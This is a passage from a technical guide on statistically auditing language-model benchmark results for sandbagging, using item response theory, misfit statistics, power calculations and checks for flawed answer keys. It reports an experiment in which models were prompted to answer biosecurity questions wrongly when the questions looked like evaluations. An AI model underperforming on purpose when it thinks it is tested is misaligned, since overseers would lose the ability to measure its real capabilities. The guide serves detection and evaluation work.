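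Asking models to rate the difficulty of both versions is not a reliable check. In Akimitsu's experiment, the models failed the red-herring versions more often but rated them about 0.2 points easier on a ten-point scale, a difference that was not quite statistically significant.

A better check is to run other models on the same pairs. If the new wording makes the items harder in general, the other models will do worse too, and the auditor can subtract their average change in log-odds from the suspect model's. It also helps to write several versions of each item, including some that change the wording just as much without adding the feature.

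Wu and colleagues' study illustrates how hard it is to isolate a feature when the items differ. Its title comes from a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Several models recommend walking because the distance is short, overlooking that the car has to be there. Wu and colleagues call this error salience bias. They wrote 1,145 questions that hide an impossible plan among irrelevant numbers and gave them to 12 models. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised the problem and rejected the plan on 54.8% of the questions. Eight of the 12 did so on less than 30%.

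Within each of the four types of impossible plan, the models succeeded less often on questions with more irrelevant numbers. But those questions also had different stories. The study's Rasch difficulties cannot correct for the differences in story, because they come from the same 12 models' responses and already include any effect of the extra numbers.

Wu and colleagues also kept only questions that a strong model had failed during development, and four of the 12 models they later tested had been used to select questions this way. They acknowledge that the failure rates therefore describe a deliberately difficult set. This selection could also have weakened the link between irrelevant numbers and failure, since a question with few irrelevant numbers had to be difficult for some other reason to stay in the set.

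In a follow-up, researchers re-asked four models the questions where they had noticed the problem but complied anyway. More than 90% of each model's failures became successes when the new prompt stated the problem outright or asked about the underlying fact without the story. This suggests that the models often had the relevant knowledge. However, stating the problem gives away the answer, and asking about the fact alone is an easier item. Because the researchers re-asked only failed questions, the 90% figure also includes any failures that would have disappeared on an ordinary rerun.

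### Formal and casual questions under sandbagging prompts

An experiment on sandbagging included a baseline for the effect of wording. Its questions were biosecurity items from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge, each rewritten as an open-ended question in two styles. The formal version looked like part of an evaluation, while the casual version had the loose spelling and punctuation of a chat message. Three models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered 200 questions in each condition. In some conditions, a system prompt told the model to answer wrongly if a question looked like a pre-deployment test and correctly if it looked like an ordinary user's question.

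| Instructions to the model | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None about sandbagging | Formal and casual versions | Only a small difference |
| Sandbag on apparent tests | Formal and casual versions | Accuracy more than 50% lower on formal versions |
| Sandbag on apparent tests | Casual versions with and without a note calling them an evaluation | Accuracy at least 50% lower with the note |

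The first row estimates how much the wording alone changes difficulty. That effect was small, so it cannot explain the large drop in the second row. The third row is the cleanest comparison because only the note changes.

The experiment was easier than a real audit in two ways. The system prompt told the models which feature to respond to, so the experimenter already knew what to test, while an auditor has to guess. An auditor also usually has no honest run of the suspect model for comparison. Changes in other models' results can serve as a baseline instead, but less precisely.

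The accuracy figures also left out refusals. If a model refuses more of the formal questions, the formal questions it answered no longer match the casual ones it answered. Refusals and other non-answers are rarely random. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave psychological questionnaires to nine models and found that the share of items without a valid answer ranged from 1.9% to 37.8%, with an average of 17.2% in English and 9.5% in Chinese. An auditor can keep the comparison fair by using only pairs in which the model answered both versions and reporting the refusal rates separately.

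### Output probability as a predictor of errors

Researchers can sometimes derive a feature from how a model was trained. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues reasoned that because language models learn to predict the next word in internet text, they would do better when the correct answer was a likely sequence of words, even on tasks with a fixed rule where likelihood should not matter. They expected the input's probability to have a smaller effect.

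GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of messages in a simple cipher when the answer was a high-probability sentence, but only 13% when it was a low-probability one. The difference is about −1.9 logits, nearly as large as the effect in the chemistry example. Both conditions used the same decoding rule but different messages, so the messages' difficulties do not cancel as they would in a paired design.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) still found the effect in OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before answering. Its accuracy on the cipher task ranged from 92% for the most probable answers to 47% for the least probable. Accuracy also depended on output probability in the other three tasks, which included decoding Pig Latin and reversing lists of words. These results are two years old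 and may not hold for current reasoning models.

The o1-preview study also shows that easy items can hide an effect. At first, the model did about equally well on common and rare versions of the same task, such as sorting words into alphabetical or reverse alphabetical order. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that began with "i", it did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse. When forming acronyms, it scored 100% using the first letter of each word and 99.9% using the second, but needed far more reasoning for the second. At 99.9% accuracy, even a γ of −2 would lower the success rate only to about 99.3%, so a test made up of items this easy provides little evidence about whether a feature matters.

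The effect of a dangerous topic can also be confused with the effect of low output probability. The names of rare pathogens and chemicals are unusual strings, so a model may fail to produce them for the same reason that GPT-4 failed to produce unlikely sentences. An auditor can control for this by including harmless questions with equally unusual answers.

### Naming the feature before looking at the failures

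McCoy and colleagues derived their feature from the training process rather than from a list of errors. An auditor who starts by reading a model's 33 failures will almost certainly find a feature that many of them share, such as unusual length, a negation or the mention of a country. If the auditor then tests that feature on the same failures, the result will look stronger than it is, because the auditor chose the feature after seeing it in many of those failures.

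The problem grows with the number of features tested. If 20 independent features have no effect and the auditor tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. With 100 features it is 99.4%. Reading through the failures amounts to trying an unknown number of features, so the auditor cannot calculate the right correction afterwards. The auditor can also adjust a feature's definition until it fits the failures, for example by changing "long questions" to "questions longer than 80 words".

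To prevent this, the auditor should write down the feature, the expected direction of its effect, the threshold and the treatment of refusals before seeing the results. Someone who has not seen the results should decide which items have the feature. The auditor can still explore the results for patterns if the test uses new data, either by exploring one half of the items and testing on the other half or by writing new items. For example, after noticing gpt-oss-20b's errors with two-sevenths, an auditor could write new problems with and without that fraction and test only that difference.

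If there are good reasons to test several features, the simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 features, each needs a p-value below 0.0025 to keep the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method is designed to keep the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results below a chosen level, such as 5%. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/20, the second with 2 × 0.05/20, and so on. It then flags every result up to the last one that falls below its limit.

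Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.03, and the rest are well above 0.05. Without a correction, the auditor would flag all four. With Benjamini–Hochberg, the auditor would flag the first three, because the fourth p-value is above its limit of 0.01. With Bonferroni, the auditor would flag only the first. Dhar and colleagues used Benjamini–Hochberg to test about 188 maths items in each language. Without it, they would have expected about nine false alarms per language even if translation had changed nothing.

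Benjamini–Hochberg suits choosing which items or features to examine further, where a few false leads do little harm. Bonferroni is safer when a single flagged feature would be enough to accuse a model of sandbagging.

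## How much data the tests need and how to set the threshold

The accuracy of a threshold depends on the null distribution used to set it, which is the distribution of the statistic when only ability and difficulty affect the results. If an auditor assumes the wrong one, a cutoff meant to flag 1% of honest models may flag 2% of them, or almost none. Even a correct cutoff has little value if the test has too few informative items to detect the failures the auditor is looking for.

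### Why l_z does not follow the normal curve

The standardised log-likelihood l_z follows a standard normal distribution only if the auditor knows the model's true ability and the test has infinitely many items. *Efficient Corrections for Standardized Person-Fit Statistics* (Gorney, Sinharay and Eckerly, 2024) separates the effects of violating each condition.

Estimating ability from the same responses used to compute l_z narrows the distribution of l_z, because the estimate shifts to fit those responses. If an honest model fails a few easy items by chance, its estimated ability drops, which makes all its failures slightly less surprising and moves l_z closer to zero. A cutoff from the normal curve therefore flags too few models.

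With few items, the distribution of l_z is lopsided. Failing a very easy item lowers l_z a lot, but passing one barely raises it, so the negative tail is longer and a strict cutoff from the normal curve flags too many models. The combined effect is generally too many false alarms at strict levels and too few at lenient ones. For l_z itself, the narrowing was stronger in simulations by Gorney and colleagues with tests of 12, 36 and 72 items. The uncorrected statistic had fewer false alarms than intended at every level from 1% to 10%.

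In 2001, the statistician Tom Snijders worked out how to correct for the narrowing in a broad class of person-fit statistics that includes l_z. Sinharay reaches the same correction by a shorter route, in a paper whose corrected version dates from October 2026. The new variance is the old one minus a single term:

corrected variance = Var(l) − (Σ P′ ln(P/(1 − P)))² / I

P′ is how fast the chance of success rises with ability. I is the Fisher information, which in the Rasch model is the sum of P(1 − P) over all items, and 1/I is roughly the variance of the ability estimate. The subtracted term is never negative, which explains why the correction reduced the variance in earlier simulations.

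In the five-band benchmark at θ = 1, Var(l) is 24.4, the sum in the brackets is 6.91 and I is 15.9. Subtracting 6.91²/15.9, or 3.0, gives a corrected variance of 21.4. Dividing by the smaller standard deviation changes the shallow model's l_z from −2.76 to −2.95. The correction depends strongly on ability. At θ = 0 the positive and negative logits cancel and the variance stays the same, while at θ = 2 it falls by 47%. An auditor who skips the correction will therefore miss the most misfit in the strongest models.

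Sinharay also corrects an error that had spread from the 2001 paper into textbooks and software. One of the paper's equations gave the statistic a nonzero mean for some kinds of ability estimate, although another result in the same paper implied a mean of zero. In simulations with 12 items and a common alternative to maximum likelihood, the false alarm rate at the 1% level was 1.6% with the unnecessary shift and 1.2% without it. The difference shrinks on longer tests.

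Snijders's correction does nothing about the lopsided tail. Gorney and colleagues propose three ways of correcting for the tail and the narrowing together, and found that all three generally kept false alarms at or below the intended level with little loss of power. Applying one of them, the Edgeworth expansion, to the shallow model gives:

| Calculation for the shallow model | Chance that an honest model scores this low |
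|---|---|
| Uncorrected l_z and the normal curve | 0.29% |
| Variance corrected | 0.16% |
| Variance and lopsidedness corrected | about 0.33% |

Here the two errors nearly cancel, so correcting only the variance makes the evidence look about twice as strong as it is. This is consistent with what Gorney and colleagues often found when they used Snijders's correction alone, which was too many false alarms at strict significance levels.

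### A threshold from real models

An auditor can avoid the formulas by computing l_z for many presumably honest models and setting the cutoff from their scores. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this with 171 models on 196 HarmBench items and set the cutoff at the 10th percentile, which was −0.87. The 10th percentile of a standard normal curve is −1.28, so a cutoff from the curve would have flagged fewer than the intended 10% of models.

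The narrowing probably explains part of the gap. In the five-band benchmark, the 10th percentile for an honest model with an ability of 2 is roughly −0.95. The cohort's own responses also determined the item parameters, which tends to make those models fit better than new ones would, so a newly released model could have more than a 10% chance of a false alarm at −0.87. The −0.87 cutoff applies only to this set of items, cohort and scoring method, and an auditor who changes any of them has to find the cutoff again.

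About 17 of the 171 models fall below the 10th percentile. If the 171 are a random sample of honest models, the true false-alarm rate at that cutoff is probably between 6% and 15%. The rate at a 1% cutoff is much less certain, because that cutoff depends on the one or two lowest values. Flagging every model at or below the second-lowest value could mean a false-alarm rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 3%.

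Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the 10% level as a policy choice about how many honest models an auditor would needlessly re-examine. That level is reasonable for a first screening, but it makes an individual flag weak evidence. Suppose an auditor checks 200 models, of which four are underperforming deliberately, and the test catches all four. It will also flag about 20 of the 196 honest models, so five out of six flags will be false. Using several benchmarks produces more false flags unless the auditor sets a stricter level. An honest model tested at the 10% level on eight independent benchmarks has a 57% chance of at least one flag.

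### Misfitting models in the calibration data

Misfitting models in the calibration cohort can hide the same misfit in a suspect model, as with the shared arithmetic flaw described earlier. Braeken and van Laar (2025) call this calibration bias in *Reducing Calibration Bias for Person Fit Assessment by Mixture Model Expansion*.

In the five-band benchmark, an honest model with an ability of 1 fails 4.7% of the easiest items. Suppose every model in the cohort has this ability, but a fifth of them fail those items 30% of the time. The cohort's average failure rate is then 9.8%, so the fit overestimates the items' difficulty. This raises the calculated chance of an honest model failing at least six of 20 such items from about 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100. If half the cohort behaves this way, the chance rises to about 1 in 8, and six failures look ordinary.

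The same models' low l_z values also lower an empirical threshold. If these models made up 5% of the cohort and had very low values, a cutoff at the cohort's 10th percentile would flag only about 5% of the honest models and miss milder cases of misfit.

One remedy is purification. The auditor fits the items, removes the models with the worst fit, and repeats until the results settle. *Robust Estimation of Item Parameters via Divergence Measures in Item Response Theory* (2025) also describes a gentler version that gives poorly fitting test-takers less weight. Both methods are flawed for language models because honest models with unusual strengths also fit poorly. Repeated removal therefore leaves a cohort that is more uniform than honest models are, and a threshold taken from it will flag too many honest models. Removing models for reasons other than their fit, such as a known connection to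 the suspect, and checking whether the suspect's result holds across a reasonable range of choices is safer.

Braeken and van Laar instead add to the measurement model a second component that describes a particular kind of abnormal responding, and fit both components together. Abnormal patterns then need not affect the item parameters for ordinary test-takers. But the auditor must specify the abnormal pattern in advance, and the extra parameters are hard to estimate from a small cohort.

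### Simulating the null distribution

Simulation accounts for estimated ability and limited test length without any correction formula. The procedure for one suspect model is:

1. Estimate the suspect's ability and calculate its chance of success on every item.
2. Draw a random success or failure for each item with that probability.
3. Estimate ability again from the simulated responses and calculate l_z.
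4. Repeat several thousand times and count how often the simulated l_z is as low as the real one.

The auditor needs to estimate ability again in step 3, because keeping the original estimate makes the simulated values too spread out and the test then flags too few models. The number of simulations limits how small a p-value can be. With 999 simulations, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 1,000, so a strict Bonferroni threshold can require many more simulations.

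This version still treats the item parameters as known, as the simulations by Gorney and colleagues did. To include uncertainty about the items, the auditor has to simulate responses for the whole cohort and refit all the items each time. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) uses this procedure to check whether a fitted model of language-model graders can recover its own parameters from simulated data. An auditor could run the same procedure and record l_z after each round. Gorney and colleagues object that resampling is computationally intensive. That matters for a testing company with many examinees, but a language-model audit usually has only a few suspect models.

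Simulated honest models differ only in ability, whereas real ones also have the stable strengths and weaknesses that Luo and colleagues found. A simulated threshold can therefore flag real models for ordinary specialisation. An empirical threshold allows for specialisation, but also for any deliberate underperformance in the cohort. If the suspect's l_z falls below the simulated threshold but not the empirical one, the auditor has evidence that a single ability score describes the model poorly, but not that the model is unusual among its peers.

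### How many easy items a test needs

A test's power is the probability that it flags a model when something really is wrong. In the easiest band of the worked example, an honest model has a 1.3% chance of four or more failures, slightly too high for a test at the 1% level, so the auditor has to set the threshold at five. The chance of five or more is only 0.2%, which makes the test stricter than intended and lowers its power.

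Now suppose the model's true failure rate on these items is 30%. The chance of exactly k failures is

C(20, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(20 − k)

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from 20. For zero to four failures, this gives 0.1%, 0.7%, 2.8%, 7.2% and 13.0%, which add up to about 24%. The power is the remaining 76%. The same calculation for other failure rates and thresholds gives:

| True failure rate | Flag at 5 of 20 | Flag at 4 of 20 | Flag at 11 of 100 |
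|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7% (honest model) | 0.2% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 4% | 13% | 42% |
| 20% | 37% | 59% | 99% |
| 30% | 76% | 89% | over 99% |

With 20 easy items, the test will almost always miss a model that fails them at twice the normal rate. If the true failure rate is 20%, accepting a false-alarm rate of 1.3% instead of 0.2% raises the power from 37% to 59%. Using 100 easy items raises the power far more and still keeps the false-alarm rate below 1%.

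Blatant cases need fewer items. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues repeated part of their sandbagging audit with 100 items instead of 196, the detection rates barely changed, though each rate came from only 11 runs.

### How many items a suspected feature needs

The direct test for a feature estimates γ, the feature's extra effect in logits. If the auditor knows the model's ability and the items' difficulties, each item with the feature contributes P(1 − P) units of information about γ. With n such items, the standard error of the estimate is

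1 / √(n P(1 − P))

A two-sided test at the 5% level requires an estimate at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To exceed that limit 80% of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.80 in total. Setting the size of γ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

n = (2.80 / γ)² / (P(1 − P))

For γ = −0.5, the first part is 31.4. At a success rate of about 72%, P(1 − P) is 0.2, so the auditor needs 31.4/0.2, or 157 items with the feature. In the easiest band, P(1 − P) is only 0.0452, so the auditor needs about 695.

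| Chance of success | P(1 − P) | Items needed for γ = −0.5 | Items needed for γ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 126 | 32 |
| 72% | 0.20 | 157 | 40 |
| 88% | 0.105 | 299 | 75 |
| 95% | 0.045 | 695 | 174 |

The formula somewhat overstates how many easy items are needed, because a negative γ makes failures more common, so each item provides more information. Allowing for this reduces the requirement from 695 items to about 506. Uncertainty about the model's ability increases the number needed. If the auditor estimates ability from an equal number of similar items without the feature, the variance of the estimate of γ doubles, and the requirement rises from 157 items to 314 of each kind. Giving the model each item with and without the feature would take about 300 pairs to detect the same effect.

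Easy items are the least useful in this table, even though the expected failure pattern makes failures on them the most suspicious. How useful they are depends on how the cause works. A shift in logits hardly changes the success rate on an item the model nearly always passes. But if the model fails 10% of the questions it could have answered, whatever their difficulty, failures on the easiest items rise from 4.7% to 14.3%, and about 56 items are enough to detect the change. On items with an even chance of success, failures rise only from 50% to 55%, and the auditor needs about 780 items. An auditor who doesn't know which kind of cause to expect should include both easy items and items of medium difficulty.

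### Saturated benchmarks

A model that scores 96% on a 198-question benchmark leaves about eight failures to analyse. Suppose 50 of the questions have a feature the auditor specified in advance, and that all 198 are about equally difficult. If the feature has no effect, about two of the eight failures will be among those 50. Four would not be convincing, since chance produces four or more 11% of the time. Five would be significant at the 5% level, since the probability of five or more by chance is 2.6%.

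The test has an 80% chance of finding five or more failures on questions with the feature only if about 70% of failures fall on those questions on average. The failure rate would then be around 11% on those questions and 1.6% on the rest, a γ of about −2, which is as strong an effect as in the dangerous-chemistry example. With eight failures, a test of 20 features that uses Bonferroni's correction would need at least seven of the failures to share a feature.

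General misfit statistics such as l_z need questions that vary in difficulty, because otherwise no failure is more surprising than another. If all the questions are equally easy, l_z is exactly zero under the Rasch model whichever ones the AI fails. Every failure then has the same weight, and the ability estimate has already made the expected number of failures equal to the actual number.

Switching to harder questions helps more than rerunning the same ones. A model that scores 75% on a benchmark of 198 questions fails about 50 of them, and each question provides about five times as much information about γ as an easier one. If the model discards a fixed share of its correct answers, however, the auditor is better off keeping the easy questions and adding many more of them.

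### Clustered items

These sample sizes assume local independence, which questions that share a passage, a template or a topic often break. A common adjustment multiplies the required number of items by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group after allowing for ability and difficulty. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.8, and the 157 items become 283. In the earlier example of four near-copies, the correlation is 1 and the multiplier is 4, so 20 items provide no more evidence than five.

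An auditor can build clustering into the simulation by adding a random term for each group of related items, which makes the whole group easier or harder for a given simulated model. The short-answer grading study does this with a testlet model, which is an item response model that includes such terms. Sinharay also mentions an extension of Snijders's correction to the Rasch testlet model. Both methods require the auditor to know which items belong together. If someone wrote all 20 dangerous-chemistry questions from three templates, the auditor has closer to three observations than 20, and no statistical correction can make up for the lack of variety.

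### What repeated runs add

Running an item again removes part of the chance variation in its result, but leaves any lasting peculiarity of that model on that item. If a share s of the variance is lasting, averaging R runs multiplies the variance by

s + (1 − s)/R

If half of the variance is lasting, five runs per item multiply the total variance by 0.6 and reduce the requirement from 157 items to about 94. Even unlimited runs could not reduce it below 79. If 80% of the variance is lasting, five runs reduce the requirement only to 132 items, so the auditor would have to collect 660 responses to save 25 items.

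Reruns are more valuable when the scoring is unstable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected responses from the same model endpoints repeatedly. With the classifier used for the Do-Not-Answer benchmark, results changed between runs on a median of 2.8% of items. With the similarity score used for TruthfulQA, the median was 25%. Both figures include differences in how providers serve the model as well as in scoring. Even at 2.8%, about five or six results on a 198-question benchmark would change between runs, which is a lot if the model has only eight failures.

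One endpoint's TruthfulQA results differed from those it gave two months earlier on 33.6% of items, compared with 2.0% in the baseline resampling. The model behind the name had apparently changed. An auditor should therefore collect the runs close together, because a later rerun may test a different model.

### Scoring the probability of the correct answer

A right-or-wrong score is the same whether a model puts 55% or 95% of its probability on the correct option. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, use the probability itself as the response and fit the two-parameter model to a mixture of these probabilities and right-or-wrong results.

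In simulations with 100 models and 100 items, scoring by probability gave the most precise estimates. When 100 models were already scored right or wrong, adding 50 scored by probability improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 scored right or wrong. Adding a few models scored right or wrong to a cohort scored by probability initially made the item estimates worse, because the method gave the noisier right-or-wrong scores the same weight as the probabilities. These gains depend on how much the simulated probabilities varied, which Takayama and Shimizu chose themselves and did not take from real models.

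They also combined two public collections of MMLU results covering 6,544 model entries. Twenty-two models appeared in both, and their estimated abilities tended to be higher when based on the right-or-wrong results than on the probabilities. Treating the most probable option as the model's answer removed much of the difference in average accuracy. An auditor who compares a suspect scored one way with a cohort scored the other way could therefore find a difference caused by the scoring.

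Probability scoring has limited use in auditing the strongest current models. Many providers do not reveal the probabilities, and a model that reasons before answering has no direct probability for the correct option when it first reads the question. The standard l_z formula also does not apply to probability scores, because its variance term assumes that each response is 0 or 1. The auditor cannot simulate new responses from the fitted model alone, because the method specifies the average probability but not how it varies. The threshold would have to come from honest models scored in the same way.

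### Cohorts of fewer than 200 models

Adding items improves the estimate of a model's ability, but better estimates of the items themselves require more models. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the error in item parameters fell with the square root of the number of models, so halving the error took four times as many models. Querying the same model repeatedly reduces noise in its responses but does not add an independent one. Related models add less information than the same number of unrelated ones. For example, 36 of the 192 models used by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are from Alibaba's Qwen family.

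Difficulty estimates are least precise for the easiest items. If 95% of 192 independent models pass an item, its estimated difficulty has a standard error of about 0.33 logits, even if the auditor knows every model's ability. If the predicted failure rate is 4.7%, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2.5% to 8.7%. With 50 models, the range is about 1.4% to 15%. Averaging over many easy items reduces this uncertainty, but a test that depends on a handful of them can be far off.

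Discrimination is harder still to estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put a log-normal prior on discrimination and a normal prior on the item's intercept, which combines discrimination and difficulty. In their split-half test, the most discriminating items kept more of their discrimination with these priors on HarmBench as well as AdvBench:

| Benchmark | Retained without priors | Retained with priors |
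|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

The difference matters for judging failures. On one of those AdvBench items, with an estimated discrimination of 2, a model whose ability is three units above the item's difficulty has a predicted failure chance of 0.25%. If only 28% of the discrimination is real, the true chance is about 16%, and a failure that looked almost impossible is ordinary. If 68% is real, the chance is 1.7%, still about seven times the prediction, so priors reduce the problem but don't remove it.

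These percentages describe the most extreme items in half-sized cohorts, and estimates from the full cohort should be more accurate. Still, the items with the highest estimated discrimination contribute some of the largest surprises to l_z, and their discrimination is also the most overestimated. Before relying on a flag, an auditor with a small cohort can recalculate l_z with equal discriminations and with stronger priors. If the flag disappears, it probably came from the item estimates. If it remains, the auditor can refit the items in every simulation, with the same priors, to see how much uncertainty in the item estimates weakens the evidence.

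## Ordinary causes that look like suspicious failure

A flag that remains after refitting shows only that something besides ability and difficulty affected the results. The cause may be a wrong answer key, a grader that misread the model's answer, or a benchmark that tests two abilities at once. These causes produce different kinds of misfit, and an auditor can check for each of them directly.

### Wrong answer keys and badly written items

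SVAMP, a set of school maths problems, includes a question about 14 bags that hold 28 cookies in total. It asks how many bags of cookies there are. The answer key gives 2, so a model that reads the question properly and answers 14 loses the mark, while a model that carelessly divides 28 by 14 gets it.

Suppose three of the 20 easiest items in the five-band benchmark have wrong answer keys but still count as easy because the auditor took the difficulties from a rubric. An honest model with an ability of 1 then fails about 3.8 of the 20 on average instead of 0.9, and its l_z averages about −1.5 instead of 0.

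The cookie question comes from Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*. They took samples from 15 older benchmarks, many of which the field had stopped using because models scored so well on them. They gave each question to several strong models and read every question that at least one model got wrong. They then corrected the wrong keys, removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete, and called the cleaned sets "platinum" benchmarks. Five of the 15 show the range:

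| Benchmark | Questions sampled | Removed as badly written | Key corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (school maths) | 300 | 27 | 3 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 300 | 26 | 1 |
| MMLU high-school maths | 270 | 2 | 0 |
| TabFact (reading tables) | 200 | 27 | 3 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 0 |

Badly written questions far outnumbered wrong answer keys. In three reading-comprehension sets, the researchers removed between 41 and 86 of 250 questions, largely because the questions had too many good answers to list. On most of the 15 benchmarks, flawed questions accounted for more than half of the models' failures. An auditor studying the last few failures on a nearly solved benchmark may therefore be looking mostly at errors in the benchmark.

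Some failures were real and systematic, and they became visible only once the flawed questions were gone. One Winograd question describes a person who stirs coffee with a pen, which turns out badly because "it got full of ink". Most of the models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee. When a question asked for the second of two events, several models named the first in over 85% of cases.

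Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that reviewing only the questions strong models fail misses any question where every model gives the same wrong answer as the key. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, describes a similar audit with the same limitation. It adds that translated benchmarks are especially at risk, because a translation can change which answer is correct. If an auditor reviews only the suspect model's failures, correcting those keys can only raise its score, and any undeserved passes remain. It is fairer to review every item that any of several strong models failed, without telling the reviewers which model failed it.

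### Finding wrong keys from the response table

Item response theory can also find wrong keys without anyone reading the questions first. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, gave 114 models 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks ask which of several responses is best, and the other three are multiple-choice versions of GPQA Diamond, MATH and GSM8K. Land and Bikel used the four-parameter model, with guessing floor c and ceiling d:

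P = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b))

On an item with a correct key, the chance of matching the key rises with ability. On an item with a wrong key, weak models that guess still match it sometimes, but strong models hardly ever do. Setting d to 0 describes this second pattern, because the formula becomes

P = c(1 − σ(a(θ − b)))

which falls from c towards 0 as ability rises. Land and Bikel fitted every item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and compared the log-likelihoods. If the falling curve fitted better, they flagged the item.

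They flagged 874 items, of which 81% had a wrong label or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the items they did not flag. Leaving aside items with no clear best answer, 95% of the 200 highest-ranked items had wrong labels. A much simpler method, counting how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the answer key, reached 91.5%, so an auditor without special software can get most of the benefit. Their method's precision among the top 100 items fell from 98% with all 114 models to 90% with 29 and 71% with seven.

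The share of flagged items ranged from under 1% on GSM8K to 32% on a subset of RM-Bench, a benchmark of paired responses. Many of the errors came from mechanical rules for choosing the "better" response. In one case, the preferred response claimed that women are expected to lead business meetings in Japan. Other errors had passed unchanged from an older benchmark into a newer one.

These precision figures depend on labels from GPT-5.4, which summarised the judgments of several strong models. If strong models share a misconception, they will fail the item and also agree that its key is wrong. Land and Bikel also point out that the curve falls when weak models guess and strong ones all choose the same tempting wrong answer. The curve would also fall if most of the strong models failed deliberately. The flagged items therefore need human review, because deleting them automatically could remove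 evidence of deliberate failure.

In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), Truong, Tu and colleagues ranked the items of nine benchmarks by how weakly success on each item correlated with success on the others, and had experts read the top 50 from each. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of the 50 items had real flaws. In GSM8K, they found 24 flawed questions that Vendrow and colleagues had missed. One is about the value of a $20,000 car after three years of losing 21% a year. The answer in the key is $7,400, which comes from subtracting 21% of the original price, $4,200, three times, but a loss of 21% of the remaining value each year leaves about $9,861.

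In another case, a prompt in the safety benchmark AIR-Bench used "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that misunderstood it and wrote about actual birds scored better. The group also compared four psychometric statistics, including discrimination, and none of them caught every flawed item in GSM8K.

An auditor cannot always tell whether an answer key is wrong. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 wrong choices in the test set of *HH-RLHF*, a collection of human choices between pairs of responses. At least two of three AI judges agreed on only 118 of the 191, and all three agreed on only 38. A person can check the key to a maths question by working out the answer, but where the key records a preference, an auditor should treat disputed items as having no correct answer and leave them out.

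### More than one ability

A model that is much better at one subject than another can misfit a one-ability scale even if every answer key is correct. Suppose half the items in each band of the five-band benchmark test mathematics and half test history, and a model has an ability of 3 in mathematics and −1 in history. It would fail about 38 items, and the Rasch model would give it a single ability of about 0.7. Its l_z would average −2.7, almost the same as the shallow model's −2.8 in the earlier example. But given its two abilities, we would expect it to fail easy history items and pass hard mathematics items.

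Multidimensional item response theory gives each model several abilities. With two, the formula is

P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − q)

θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, a₁ and a₂ are the item's discriminations for each, and q sets how hard the item is overall. A pure mathematics item has a₂ = 0. An item with both discriminations above zero draws on both abilities, and strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. The software can estimate the discriminations from the response table, so nobody has to say beforehand which items test what.

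Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how many abilities their eight safety benchmarks need, using 134 models and 5,055 items. They estimated the item parameters from four-fifths of the models and calculated how probable the remaining models' responses were, repeating this until they had held out every model once. The last column converts their totals into the probability that the fit gave to a typical observed response (the geometric mean):

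| Abilities | Held-out log-likelihood | Gain | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −281,521 | | 66.0% |
| 2 | −266,803 | 14,718 | 67.4% |
| 3 | −260,009 | 6,794 | 68.1% |
| 4 | −257,724 | 2,286 | 68.4% |

The gains look very large because they are summed over about 677,000 responses. The improvement per response is small, but l_z also sums many small surprises, so it can still flag a model that differs from its peers on the second ability. The Bayesian criterion was lowest with two abilities. The researchers consider at least two well supported and use a third to describe the remaining structure.

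In a separate analysis of benchmark-level abilities, models that did well on HarmBench, by refusing harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Ability on OR-Bench-Hard had correlations of between −0.77 and −0.67 with ability on HarmBench and a similar benchmark. On a single safety scale, a very cautious model would pass hard HarmBench items and fail easy OR-Bench items, and an auditor could mistake the effect of its caution for a suspicious failure.

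Other benchmarks may need only one ability. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE’s Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson studied 29 models on 428 items from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. They concluded that one general factor accounts for 99.8% of the variance the items share. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because they calculated it from a fit that allowed only one ability. With 428 items, their formula would give about 99% even if each item had a correlation of only 0.4 with that ability. Better evidence for a single ability is that subject labels such as physics or history explained only 3.5% of the variation in the main patterns of response. However, 29 models are too few to rule out a second ability.

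### BenchMIRT and the interaction map

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), applied the multidimensional approach to a wider mix of tests. It used 100 openly available models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six for reasoning and ten for safety. The method was not given these categories, but it found two main abilities that matched them.

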